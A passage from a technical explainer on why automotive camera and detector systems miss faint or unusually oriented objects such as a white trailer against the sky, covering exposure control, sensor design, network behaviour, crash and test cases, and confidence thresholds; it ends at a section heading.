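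This rule can produce the saturated case in the worked example. Suppose the sky, at 10,000 cd/m², fills a third of the image, and the road and trees in the rest average 2,000 cd/m². If the camera saturates at 8,000 cd/m², it records the sky as 255 and the rest as about 64 on average. The overall average is (255 + 64 + 64) / 3, or about 128, which is mid-gray, so the rule makes no further change. The camera then also records any trailer brighter than 8,000 cd/m² as 255, the same value as the sky behind it.

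*Optimize-at-Capture* (2026), a study of in-car cameras that read a driver's pulse from the face, shows the same effect in real video. The dark roof and rear seats filled most of the frame, so the camera automatically lengthened the exposure and the driver's face saturated. When bright sky dominates the frame, the exposure shortens instead. Liu and colleagues found that metering on the whole image often made the exposure too short to show cars in the shadows.

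Tunnel exits combine this problem with a delay in adjusting the exposure. From inside, the exit is a small bright patch in a dark frame, so the camera exposes for the walls and the patch saturates. A stopped car just outside can be invisible within it. When the car carrying the camera drives out, the whole image turns white until the camera reduces its exposure.

The delay occurs because the camera uses each frame to set the exposure of the next. Suppose the scene outside is 100 times brighter than the tunnel. When every pixel is 255, the average is also 255, so the mid-gray rule halves the exposure. It does this whether the scene is 3 times too bright or 50 times, because both produce the same saturated image. The rule therefore needs about seven frames to correct a hundredfold change. At 30 frames per second, this takes just under a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 m/s (67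 mph) travels 7 m.

A controller that adjusts exposure more gradually takes longer. *Camera Sensor Arrangement for Crop/Weed Detection Accuracy in Agronomic Images* describes a tractor camera that changes its exposure by 20% at each step. At that rate, the same correction takes 21 frames, or 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 21 m. These figures are calculated, not measured on a production car, and a carmaker could shorten the delay by using a map or a separate light sensor to anticipate the exit.

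### How much exposure matters to a detector

Liu and colleagues used a simulation to test how much a wrong exposure harms car detection. They generated about 5,000 city scenes with realistic lighting, passed them through a model of a lens and sensor, and trained a detector from scratch on the resulting images. They measured performance by the distance at which average precision for cars falls to 0.5.

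In bright scenes, the best of three exposure times was 0.12 milliseconds, which gave a distance of about 140 m. An exposure of 12 milliseconds reduced the distance to 125 m, and one of 0.012 milliseconds reduced it to 100 m. In dim scenes, the 12-millisecond exposure was best, with a distance of about 130 m, and the two shorter exposures gave 35 m or less.

Gross overexposure in bright light reduced the detector's performance surprisingly little. One likely reason is that a detector can still find a car with a saturated body by its dark parts, such as the tires, the windows and the shadow underneath. The detector had also learned from images made with the same simulated camera, which may have led it to rely on those parts. A detector trained mostly on well-exposed images could do worse. The plain side of a trailer also has fewer dark parts than a car.

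The researchers also tested exposure control that meters only a central patch covering about 1% of the image. On average, it did as well as combining three exposures. But in one scene, a shiny white car in that patch lowered the exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building, which it found when using three combined exposures. Such scenes were too rare to affect the average precision, although they are the ones that matter for safety.

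Since then, researchers have trained neural networks to choose the exposure that most helps the detector, rather than the most pleasing picture. Onzon, Mannan and Heide published an influential version in 2021, and *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review, lists further exposure-control methods from 2023 to 2025. Yan and colleagues compared a modified version of the 2021 method with the mid-gray rule on about 550 test images from Waymo's public driving data. With sensors of the same size and resolution, the learned method raised mAP from the mid-gray rule's 0.297 to 0.316. When they also let a search program choose the sensor, mAP rose to 0.331.

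The gain from learned exposure alone was not robust to stronger noise. With noise 20 times stronger, this method's mAP was 0.272, below the 0.289 of the mid-gray rule with a different sensor. The network had learned to lengthen the exposure to suppress noise, which blurred the image. The jointly designed camera scored 0.319 in the same test. The experiment used software to add noise and blur to existing photographs, and this cannot restore detail that the original camera had saturated. The results therefore provide little evidence about the white trailer.

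### Sensors with more range, and raw data

High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras are designed to reduce saturation. They usually take several exposures of different lengths and, for each pixel, keep the longest one that did not saturate. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, three exposures extended the range a hundredfold while still allowing 60 images per second. Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, consider multiple captures too inefficient for real-time driving. Many newer automotive sensors partly avoid this problem by using a large and a small light-sensitive area in each pixel, which capture light at the same time.

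When a camera combines exposures, it switches from a long exposure to a short one at a certain brightness, and the pixel's signal suddenly comes from far fewer photons. According to *Contrast Transfer Accuracy (CTA)*, a page from the German camera-testing company Image Engineering, the signal-to-noise ratio can drop at this switch from an acceptable value to a critically low one. An object near that brightness may therefore look noisier in the image than a darker one.

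Contreras and colleagues propose a modulo sensor, whose pixels wrap back to zero when they fill up. If each pixel has 256 levels and wraps at 8,000 cd/m², the sensor records the trailer as 128 and the sky as 64, where an ordinary camera would record both as 255. Software must work out how many times each pixel wrapped, mainly from its neighbors. In their experiments, the detector YOLOv10 did about as well on these images as on HDR images, and much better than on saturated ones. *Autoregressive High-Order Finite Difference Modulo Imaging* (2025) reports a similar benefit on KITTI, a public collection of driving images. Both are research results, and this kind of sensor would still have to be shown to work in a car.

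Another proposal is to skip the image processor and give the network raw sensor data, which Tesla has promoted as "photon counting". This is reasonable because makers generally tune image processors for human eyes, as Lin and colleagues note, and raw data keeps brightness levels that compression would merge. But Liu and colleagues found almost no difference in daylight between a detector trained on raw data and one trained on processed images. Two very different brightness curves also gave the same precision, though the pictures looked nothing alike to a person. An earlier study had found that processing mattered, but it started with a network trained on ordinary photographs.

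The daytime result comes from simulated scenes that mostly fell within the sensor's range, so raw data may help more where compression is severe. Raw data cannot help when the sensor itself saturates, because it contains the same saturated pixels. None of these methods helps when an object truly matches its background, and haze needs a different remedy, such as the short-wave infrared cameras that some developers are testing.

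### Measuring contrast before a camera reaches the road

The traditional signal-to-noise ratio can badly mislead a carmaker comparing how well cameras preserve contrast. In a fully saturated patch, every pixel has the value 255, so the patch has no noise and a perfect ratio, but it contains no information about the scene. More generally, Image Engineering's *Contrast Signal-to-Noise Ratio (CSNR)* notes that an effect that reduces contrast can also reduce noise, and so improve the ratio.

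Contrast detection probability, which Marc Geese presented in 2018, measures contrast directly. A tester films two patches of known contrast, computes the contrast between many pairs of pixels, and reports the share that falls within chosen limits. Imatest's *Contrast Detection Probability*, the documentation for a camera-testing program, writes this as an integral, where p(c) is the distribution of measured contrasts and L and H are the limits:

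CDP = ∫ p(c) dc, from c = L to c = H

Suppose a tester accepts a measured contrast from 0.1 to 0.3 for the illustrative trailer, and the random noise in each pixel is about 5 brightness levels. With patch values of 191 and 159, the probability that the measured contrast falls in this range is about 96%. With scattered light and values of 175 and 159, the probability drops to about 50%. With both patches saturated, it is zero.

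The measure, now called contrast transfer accuracy, is part of an effort by the engineering body IEEE to give carmakers and suppliers common methods for testing car cameras. IEEE approved the project, P2020, on May 12, 2016 (IEEE, 2025), five days after the Williston crash and well before Tesla's explanation was public. The first edition of the standard, IEEE 2020-2024, did not appear until March 2025, and a further project under the same name covers flare, dynamic range, contrast and noise. According to Image Engineering, the evaluator sets the limits for contrast transfer accuracy to suit the camera's task, so a good score depends on the limits chosen.

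A good score also does not guarantee good detection. *ISP Tuning for Improved Image Quality in Machine Vision* (Geever, Brophy and colleagues, 2024) found that scenes with similar contrast transfer accuracy could have very different detection results. Adding noise and artificially sharpening edges, for instance, gave similar contrast scores but different average precision. Sharpness predicted detection better, at least for some detectors. But Lin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that traditional measures, including sharpness, correlated poorly with the performance of vision software. An engineer can use these tests to reject a camera that fails to capture the contrast between the trailer and the sky, but has to run the detector to learn whether it finds the trailer when the camera does capture that contrast.

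## What a trained detector does with faint and unfamiliar objects

Suppose that scattered light has halved the trailer's contrast, as in the earlier example, so the camera records the trailer as 175 and the sky as 159. A person could still see the trailer on a screen without much trouble. Whether a detector finds it depends on what the network learned in training.

### How a faint edge passes through the network

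The first layer of a typical detector slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. Training usually makes some filters respond to edges. A simple edge filter has three rows, each with weights −1, 0 and +1. Over plain sky, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the sum is zero. At the trailer's left edge, where the pixel values are 159 for the sky and 191 for the trailer, the sum is 3 × (191 − 159), or 96. Scattered light reduces the sum to 48.

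The network then adds a learned offset and replaces any negative result with zero. With an offset of −60, the clear edge gives 36 and the faint edge gives 0, so halving the contrast eliminates this filter's response. A real layer has dozens of filters with different offsets, and a faint edge usually activates some of them, though more weakly.

Most networks also rescale the responses between layers, which engineers call normalization. Batch normalization, common in YOLO-type detectors, rescales by averages that stay fixed after training, so an edge at half strength remains at half strength. Divisive normalization, which comes from research on the brain's visual system, divides each response by the activity around it:

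output = response / (β + weighted sum of neighboring responses)

The network divides each response by a learned constant β plus the sum of the neighboring responses. If β = 10 and the neighbors add up to twice the response, a strong edge with a response of 96 gives 96 / (10 + 192), or 0.48, and a faint edge with a response of 12 gives 12 / (10 + 24), or 0.35. The contrast falls to an eighth, but the output falls by only about a quarter. The division also boosts noise relative to strong edges. A stray response of 5 comes out at 0.25, not far below the faint edge.

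Later layers combine edges into corners and wheels, and then into whole vehicles, but a large plain surface has few edges to combine. In a camera with a 50-degree view and 1,280 pixels across, the side of a 53-foot trailer 40 m away covers about 556 by 110 pixels. If a filter is 7 pixels wide, about 94% of its positions inside that rectangle contain only white paint, where an edge filter returns zero. Some filters respond to brightness alone, but a plain bright area could just as well be sky or a building. The detector has to rely on the outline, the wheels, the shadow underneath and any lettering, and it has even less information if the upper edge is faint.

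### How close a network can come to the ideal

The highest accuracy any detector could achieve on a faint pattern can be calculated with an ideal observer, a procedure that is given the exact pattern and the statistics of the noise. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* (Reith and Wandell, 2019) compared trained networks with this ideal observer. For each pixel, the ideal observer computes the probability of the recorded number of photons with the pattern present and with it absent. It then multiplies each set of probabilities across all the pixels and picks the more likely answer.

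The simulated camera collects about 300 photons per pixel from a plain gray background, and the count in each pixel varies randomly by about 17 (the square root of 300). A patch that is 0.1% brighter adds only 0.3 photons per pixel, which is too few to detect in any single pixel. But over 10,000 pixels the patch adds 3,000 photons, while the total varies randomly by only about 1,730. A detector that sums the photon counts over the whole patch can therefore find it fairly often.

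ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, had to detect whether a pattern was present. The researchers scored it with d′, a standard measure of the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after both are converted to units of standard deviation. They defined sensitivity as 1 divided by the contrast at which d′ reached 1.5, a score that corresponds to finding about 77% of the patterns with 23% false alarms.

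ResNet-18's sensitivity was on average 2.86% below that of an ideal observer for simple stripes and 5.87% below for faces. A support vector machine, a simpler method that learns one weight per pixel, fell 63% short on the stripes. ResNet-18 did worse on textures, falling 18% below the ideal for repeating ones and reaching only about a third of the ideal sensitivity for irregular ones. Scrambling the pixels of a striped pattern cut the network's sensitivity by 70% compared with the ideal observer, which loses nothing from scrambling.

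This is probably because the network uses the same small filters everywhere in the image. Its first layer has about 3,100 weights, roughly 2% of the number the ideal observer needs. Small filters work well for stripes, edges and faces, whose structure they can pick up, but detecting an irregular texture requires a separate weight for almost every pixel. Sensitivity also depended on the architecture, and two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had only about half the ideal sensitivity for a picture made up of several faces.

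These conditions favored the network. The researchers trained a separate network for each pattern at each contrast, and ResNet-18 needed at least 100,000 examples to reach its best performance. The background was plain, and photon noise was the only noise. A road detector has to find many kinds of objects at any size in cluttered scenes. The network still kept up with the ideal observer when a striped patch could be in any of 16 places, although both lost about half their sensitivity.

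The contrasts in this experiment were far lower than in the trailer example. For one repeating texture, ResNet-18 needed a contrast of about 0.0012. By the similar Michelson formula, the trailer at 175 against a sky at 159 has a contrast of about 0.05, some 40 times as much, and it covers tens of thousands of pixels. If a detector misses that trailer in an otherwise clean image, the information was in the image but the network had not learned to use it.

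### What training on altered contrast gains and costs

Networks given ordinary training vary in how well they recognize low-contrast images. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2018) tested eight classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without drawing a box around it. The test used pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs, and varied their contrast by shifting pixel values toward mid-gray. Four networks kept most of their accuracy down to 40% of the original contrast, and one of them, Inception-V3, did so down to 15%. The other four lost accuracy quickly as contrast fell.

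To find out why, the researchers measured how often the filter that responded most strongly at each place in the image remained the strongest when the contrast changed. In Inception-V3, it did so 61% of the time in the third layer and 98% in the fifth. The third layer is the last before the first pooling step, where the network shrinks its map of responses by keeping only the strongest in each small neighborhood. All four robust networks had more than one layer before this step, while the fragile ones had only one. The extra layers seemed to absorb the change in contrast before it reached later layers.

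The eight networks differed in training as well as architecture, so comparing them could not separate the two effects. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner followed up their comparison by training three architectures under identical conditions (*Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, 2019). The results depended mainly on whether the training images varied in contrast. Architecture made little difference, and extra layers before pooling helped only slightly.

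Contrast augmentation means deliberately varying the contrast of training images. Researchers took trained networks and trained them for five more passes through the ImageNet training images, giving each image a random contrast between 1% and 100%. At 5% contrast, black and white are only about 13 brightness levels apart out of 256. The extra training raised ResNet50's accuracy on such images from 7% to 71%, while its accuracy at full contrast stayed at 74%. The old and new weights were more than 99.9% correlated, with the largest changes in the first few layers.

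Retraining had little effect on accuracy for blurred or noisy images. The retrained networks did up to about 20% better when the researchers adjusted the brightness curve to lighten the darker tones, and up to about 2% worse when they adjusted it to darken them.

The result is encouraging for cars but easy to overrate. Contrast in these images fell evenly, so a single multiplication would restore it. On the road, the trailer's upper edge may be faint against a bright sky while the lane markings, the trees and the shadow under the trailer keep their full contrast. A network can learn to handle an even loss of contrast without learning to handle a local one. Faint edges from a real camera are often noisy, and here the extra training did not help with noise. Naming the one main object in a photograph is also easier than finding every vehicle in a street.

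In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to driving. They trained networks to assign a class to every pixel in clear daytime street scenes from German cities, then tested them on the same kind of scenes with simulated fog. They scored the networks by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

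| Training | Clear | Visibility 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Clear images, with divisive normalization | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Clear and foggy images | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Divisive normalization helped most in the thickest fog and increased the number of weights by only 1.8%. But adding fog to the training images helped far more. Part of that gain may be specific to the simulation, because the same method produced the fog for training and testing. There was also some benefit on real night scenes, which neither network had trained on. The score there rose from 0.24 to 0.34, which is still poor.

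Developers increasingly build detectors on foundation models, general-purpose networks trained on huge collections of images. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how 45 such models and variants respond to faint patterns. They gave each model a plain gray image and the same image with a faint patch of stripes, and measured how much the model's two outputs differed. The models tended to respond weakly to faint patterns, and their responses varied irregularly as the stripes got finer or coarser. Bigger models, or models that did better at their usual tasks, were not reliably closer to human vision.

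The same models did much better on another task from human vision research, in which one pattern partly hides another. The researchers suggest that natural photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds. If they are right, a pale trailer against a clear sky is close to the kind of image these models have learned least about.

A weak response may still carry the information, though, and a detector built on the model might learn to amplify it, much as the networks in the ideal observer experiment learned to find very faint stripes when trained only for that task. Together, the two results suggest that networks can use weak contrast, but that general training on photographs puts little pressure on them to learn how.

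### Objects that are clear but look wrong

A detector can also fail on an object that stands out clearly if the object looks unlike the examples it was trained on. The vision chip in the Williston Tesla, for instance, was trained to recognize vehicles from behind, so the side of a trailer was unfamiliar to it in any light.

Experiments with rotated objects isolate this effect best. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 3D models of 51 everyday objects upright and at odd angles, with no background. People and networks chose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50%. Both identified upright objects easily. On the rotated ones, people with unlimited viewing time scored 98.9%, and the best of five networks trained only for vision scored 70.1%.

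That comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images because they had fooled another network. On the other rotated images, the best vision network scored 82%, while people still scored close to 100%. Most models that combine vision and language had the same weakness, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%. So the weakness is not inherent in neural networks, and models have improved a good deal since 2024. But a large model of this kind is hard to run many times a second in a car. People's scores also fell toward those of the networks when they saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, which suggests that recognizing odd views takes extra processing.

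The way a detector computes its confidence score helps to explain such failures. The last layer adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum, s, into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A simplified truck detector might start at −4 and add 2 for rear doors, 2 for tail lights, 1 for a license plate and 1 for wheels. A truck seen from behind gets a sum of 2, which a logistic function converts to a score of 0.88. From the side, the detector might find only the wheels and a long rectangle that adds 0.5. The sum is then −2.5 and the score is 0.08, which is too low to pass most detection thresholds. Better light would not help much, because the rear doors, tail lights and license plate are not on that side of the truck. The cues inside a real network don't have names like these, but the arithmetic is similar.

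Training can make this worse. If a few training images contain unlabeled overturned trucks, the network learns to treat overturned trucks as background.

*DASH* (2025), a study of errors in vision-language models, gives examples of failures by the detector it used for checking. The detector gave some clearly visible pots and faucets scores below 0.1 and also failed on plush mice and colored eggs.

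Confident mistakes come from a different step. Many networks choose a class by turning the classes' raw scores into shares that add up to 1. With raw scores of 4 for a traffic sign, 1 for a truck and 0 for a car, the traffic sign gets a share of 0.94. The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −1, −4 and −5 also give the traffic sign 0.94, even though they would mean a poor match with every class. A class can therefore get a high share just because the other classes fit even worse.

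A detector trained on a fixed set of classes may miss hazards outside those classes. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the examples of a dead animal on the road and an object flying toward the car.

### Unfamiliar objects on the road

Real crashes are usually harder to interpret than the rotation experiment. On June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the top of a box truck that had tipped over on a freeway in Taiwan. The day was clear and sunny, according to a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database. According to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020), another vehicle had slowed and driven around the truck, and the Tesla's driver reportedly told emergency responders that Autopilot was on.

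Unfamiliar appearance is only one possible explanation for this crash. Few training images show the roof of a truck at road level, but the truck was also white, and it was not moving, which can lead a system to ignore it. News reports can't show what the car's software registered. The crash proves little more than that good weather was not enough to prevent it.

In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backward. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the safety risk as "incorrect prediction of the future motion of another vehicle". On that account, the software detected the vehicle but wrongly predicted where it would go. An unusual arrangement can cause errors after detection, so a strange crash scene is poor evidence that the detector missed anything.

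IIHS, the insurers' research body, ran a more controlled test, described in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). The researchers drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward an adult mannequin crossing the road at night, with street lighting of 10 lux, 20 lux or none. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers by making a body's movement easy to recognize.

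The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 runs. The other two cars hit it in more than 80% of theirs. With its low beams on, the Honda CR-V slowed for black or white clothing when there was street lighting, but never for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda CX-5 cut its speed by more than half for the jacket but did not slow for the strips in any lighting.

The strips must have been among the brightest things in the headlights, so too little contrast is an unlikely explanation. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have seen separate bright segments instead of a whole person, and they conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are "too brittle". The Mazda's results partly support the segment explanation, since the jacket lights up a large connected part of the body and the strips do not. The Honda's failure with the jacket is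 harder to explain this way. Strong reflections might have saturated part of its camera image, which would be a contrast problem.

Brighter clothing isn't always better. Under 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for a mannequin in black but by only about a third for one in white.

The researchers did at most a few runs of each combination, and they measured braking rather than detection, so a later rule in the system could have suppressed a good detection. Their worry about test design still seems right, because testing organizations use standard mannequins, and a carmaker that tunes its software to them may end up with a system that recognizes little else. Road workers and emergency crews also wear reflective strips, usually on bright fabric, but this test doesn't show whether the fabric would solve the problem.

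### Finding rare cases and teaching them

The obvious remedy is to collect more examples of unusual objects. Suppose an overturned truck blocks a car's lane once in every 10 million km. One driver will almost certainly never meet one, but a million cars that each drive 40 km a day would meet about four a day. A carmaker can program its cars to save a short video when, for example, the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nothing, or a detection flickers on and off. People then label the videos and the company trains the detector on them, a process engineers call mining for rare cases.

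Collecting failures from video saved by cars only finds those that leave some sign. If the detector misses an object in the next lane and nobody reacts, nothing triggers the car to save the video. Carmakers also publish little about how many failures of each kind this method has removed, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well it works.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a way to find silent misses by comparing the detector's internal description of an image with a foundation model's. During training, the software learns to make the two descriptions point in the same direction. Afterwards, a large angle between them marks an image where the detector may have missed something. The method depends on the two networks failing in different ways, which isn't guaranteed because foundation models also have trouble with unusual views. *Evaluating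 Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that their accuracy falls as the viewpoint moves away from those in the reference images. DINOv3, generally the best model in that study, was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles.

Artificial images are another source of rare cases. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) argued that rendering enough unusual views would require a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist. Flipping or cropping ordinary photographs is no substitute, because it cannot show parts of an object that the camera missed, such as the underside of a truck. A recent experiment with driving models suggests that even a small library can help considerably, at least in teaching a car to react.

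In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, in the path that the moving car had taken. They used 42 models of people and seven of vehicles. The original and edited scenes differ only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path must come from the object. The moving car was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and would have reached the object in half a second to two seconds.

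The researchers tested six driving systems built on foundation models, four on vision-language models and two on video-generation models. Their developers had promoted such systems partly for their ability to handle rare situations. All six reacted weakly. In the best case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, one system still planned an unsafe path 62% of the time. Excluding cases where even hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

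Poor visibility can't explain this, because an ordinary detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images. The objects were also familiar ones, though it was unusual to have one so close in the car's path. Two of the systems write out their reasoning before they plan, and they often mentioned the pedestrian but still failed to avoid it. They described the inserted car as stationary in at most a third of cases, perhaps because vehicles ahead are usually moving in their training data.

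A short round of extra training on edited scenes then taught one of the six systems to brake hard. The system also braked for inserted objects it had not trained on and in unedited real scenes, and its normal driving got almost no worse. This is good evidence that a little training on examples of the right situation can fix a specific weakness, as it did for contrast, but much weaker evidence that broad pretraining covers rare situations by itself.

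### Detecting things without a fixed list of classes

An open-vocabulary detector looks for image regions that match a written description, such as "overturned truck". It doesn't need a fixed list of classes, but someone still has to think of the description in advance, and the match may be poor if the object looks nothing like the pictures usually paired with those words.

A detector that responds to more things also tends to raise more false alarms. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that OWLv2, a detector of this type, often marked nonexistent traffic signs and street lights in images from a driving simulator. The study suggests that using real images or doing some additional training could reduce the problem. To avoid needless braking, designers may have to set a higher confidence threshold and lose some of the additional correct detections.

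Occupancy prediction detects obstacles without classifying them. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes, and a network estimates whether each one contains something solid. During training, lidar measurements usually supply the right answers. A truck on its side still fills the lane, so the network can mark that space as blocked without recognizing a truck. This is probably the most natural approach to unfamiliar objects, and Tesla is among the companies that have presented a version of it.

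The network still has to work out from the images where the surfaces are. It can estimate distance from the way a point shifts between cameras or between frames, but a plain white wall has few points to follow. It can also learn typical shapes, but then it depends partly on objects looking familiar. A trailer is especially difficult because the space under it is empty, so the network has to place the body about three feet above the road. If the trailer's edges aren't visible in the image, occupancy prediction will miss it for the same reason as any other camera method.

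Researchers usually score these networks by the average overlap between predicted and actual occupied space. A network could score well by predicting roads, buildings and parked cars correctly while missing a rare object in the lane. A direct test would be to place unfamiliar objects in the lane and count how often each method reports the lane as blocked.

### Telling the two causes apart

A faint, unfamiliar object gives a detector two reasons to fail, and looking at a single failure won't reveal which one mattered. The way to find out is to change one factor at a time. Suppose a tester shows a detector the same truck from behind and from the side, first with strong contrast and then with weak contrast, and gets these invented detection rates:

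| | Strong contrast | Weak contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Rear view | 95% | 85% |
| Side view | 60% | 20% |

With strong contrast, turning the truck sideways lowers the detection rate by 35 percentage points, which low contrast can't explain. Weak contrast lowers the rate by 10 points in the rear view but 40 in the side view, so the two causes reinforce each other. An investigator who had tested only the faint side view would have measured a 20% detection rate and could have attributed the misses to either cause.

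It is hard to test the effect of one property while keeping everything else constant. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how flashing emergency lights disturb detectors, tried to test the effect of a vehicle's color. It filmed four vehicles from 5 m away: a white and a silver Toyota RAV4, a yellow Fiat Panda and a red Peugeot 207. Every pair except the two Toyotas differs in shape as well as color.

The IIHS test has a similar gap, because reflective strips change both the figure's brightness and its apparent shape. Strips of ordinary white cloth in the same places would keep the pattern without the strong reflection. If the Mazda also failed to respond to a figure wearing these, the pattern would be the more likely cause.

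When researchers can't stage an experiment, they can look for causes statistically in recorded data. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) estimates the separate effects of size, speed and brightness on whether a detector finds each of about 53,000 objects. It leaves out overexposed images because there were too few of them, although those are the relevant ones for a trailer under a bright sky. It also measures brightness as an average over the whole image, which is a poor indicator of the contrast between one object and its background.

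*Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026), a similar analysis of lidar detectors in snow, found that the heaviness of the snowfall made almost no difference to which objects the detectors missed. Distance mattered in one of the two data sets, and the number of laser points on the object mattered in both. Observers could therefore blame snow for misses that come mostly from distance. But the analysis could also understate the snow's effect, because snowflakes can block some of the laser points, and the analysis would attribute the effect of that loss to the number of points.

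For the white trailer, a tester could use the method of Theodoridis and colleagues and insert the same trailer into real road scenes, changing only its brightness in one series and only its angle in another. The trailer should cover a similar number of pixels each time, since a truck seen from behind is much smaller in the image than one seen from the side. The tester should record the best score before the threshold is applied, because trailers that score 0.45 and 0.02 may both be missing from the final list, but for very different reasons. A few runs with a real trailer on a test track would show whether the detector was reacting to the trailer or to an artifact of the inserted image.

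## Why a system may ignore an object it has partly detected

Each cue that fades from an image lowers the sum behind the detector's confidence score, so the network often gives the box around a faint trailer a low score. If the score is 0.2, the system discards the box at a threshold of 0.25, the default in the software that many developers use to run YOLO detectors. At a threshold of 0.15, the system keeps the box from the same network and image, and the car may brake.

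A lower threshold also lets through more false detections from shadows, signs and bits of roadside, so the designer has to decide how many of these to accept so that the system doesn't discard the trailer.

### The price of a miss

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, express this decision as a single number, λ, which is how many false alarms the designer would accept to avoid one miss. Take a box with probability p of containing a real object. If the system keeps it, the expected cost is 1 − p false alarms. If the system drops it, the expected cost is p misses, which are worth λp false alarms. Keeping the box is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

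1 − p ≤ λp

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm (λ = 1), the system should keep boxes with a probability of at least 0.5. The threshold falls to about 0.09 if a miss is 10 times as bad (λ = 10), and to about 0.01 if it is 100 times as bad (λ = 100). The system should keep a trailer with a true probability of 0.2 only if λ is at least 4.

Developers often avoid deciding how many false alarms a miss should count for by choosing the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one figure. But using F1 still gives misses a weight relative to false alarms. For the detector that Taylor and colleagues studied, it corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, so a miss counts for about 1.8 false alarms. Hardly anyone would defend a weight that low when the missed object is a pedestrian in the road.

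Using one λ for every object is also crude. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that standard scores penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane as much as missing a vehicle 10 m straight ahead. They calculated how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error on two public driving datasets, and 65% to 93% of the errors required less than the levels they had chosen as critical. A designer could therefore use a lower threshold in the car's own path than at the roadside.

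The harm from a false detection also depends on how the car responds. Easing off the accelerator for a shadow does little harm, but braking fully may do a lot. For the same possible trailer, a probability of 0.01 could be enough to justify easing off, while full braking could require at least 0.2.

### When the score is not a probability

The rule requires a true probability, so raw confidence scores must be calibrated first. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives an example of an image classifier whose scores were too close to 0 and 1.

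Engineers usually correct the scores by fitting a curve to the share of boxes at each score that contain a real object. If 40% of the boxes that score 0.6 contain one, the curve converts 0.6 to 0.4. The curve holds only for the mix of images they used to fit it.

The mix of real and harmless objects affects the right threshold even if the detector behaves identically everywhere. Suppose that shadows, bridges and other harmless things produce a box like the trailer's once every 10,000 km. On a freeway, a crossing trailer might produce one only once every million kilometers. Then 1 such box in 101 is real, and the system should keep such a box only if λ is at least 100. On a divided highway with side roads, a crossing trailer might produce one every 10,000 km. Half the boxes are then real, and λ = 1 is enough. These rates are invented, but they show how a threshold tuned on freeways could be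 far too high at an intersection like the one near Williston. The investigators did not publish the thresholds in that car, so nobody outside Tesla can check whether this happened.

Changes in light and weather also alter the scores. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changed conditions, scores can become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's class, size and position in the image. When a score is too low, the system discards a correct detection.

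Taylor and colleagues measured an example of this. They trained a small second model on driving images from BDD100K to estimate p from the detector's output for each box. On other BDD100K images, the estimates were off by an average of 0.11 percentage points. On images of real fog from a different collection, 17% of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut contained real objects. A designer who had set λ to 10 would in effect have used a λ of about 5, and the system would have dropped boxes worth keeping.

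Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores doesn't help when it has drawn no box around an object. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that a detector gives no probability that a region is empty, so there is no score to correct. Low confidence isn't a good warning sign either. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify frames with a missed object from a lidar detector's highest score in each frame, assuming that a low score would indicate a miss. This did slightly worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so have a higher top score. Their own monitor, which uses activity inside the network over several frames, did better than guessing, but to catch 95% of the frames with a miss it also flagged 76% of the frames without one.

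### Setting a limit on misses

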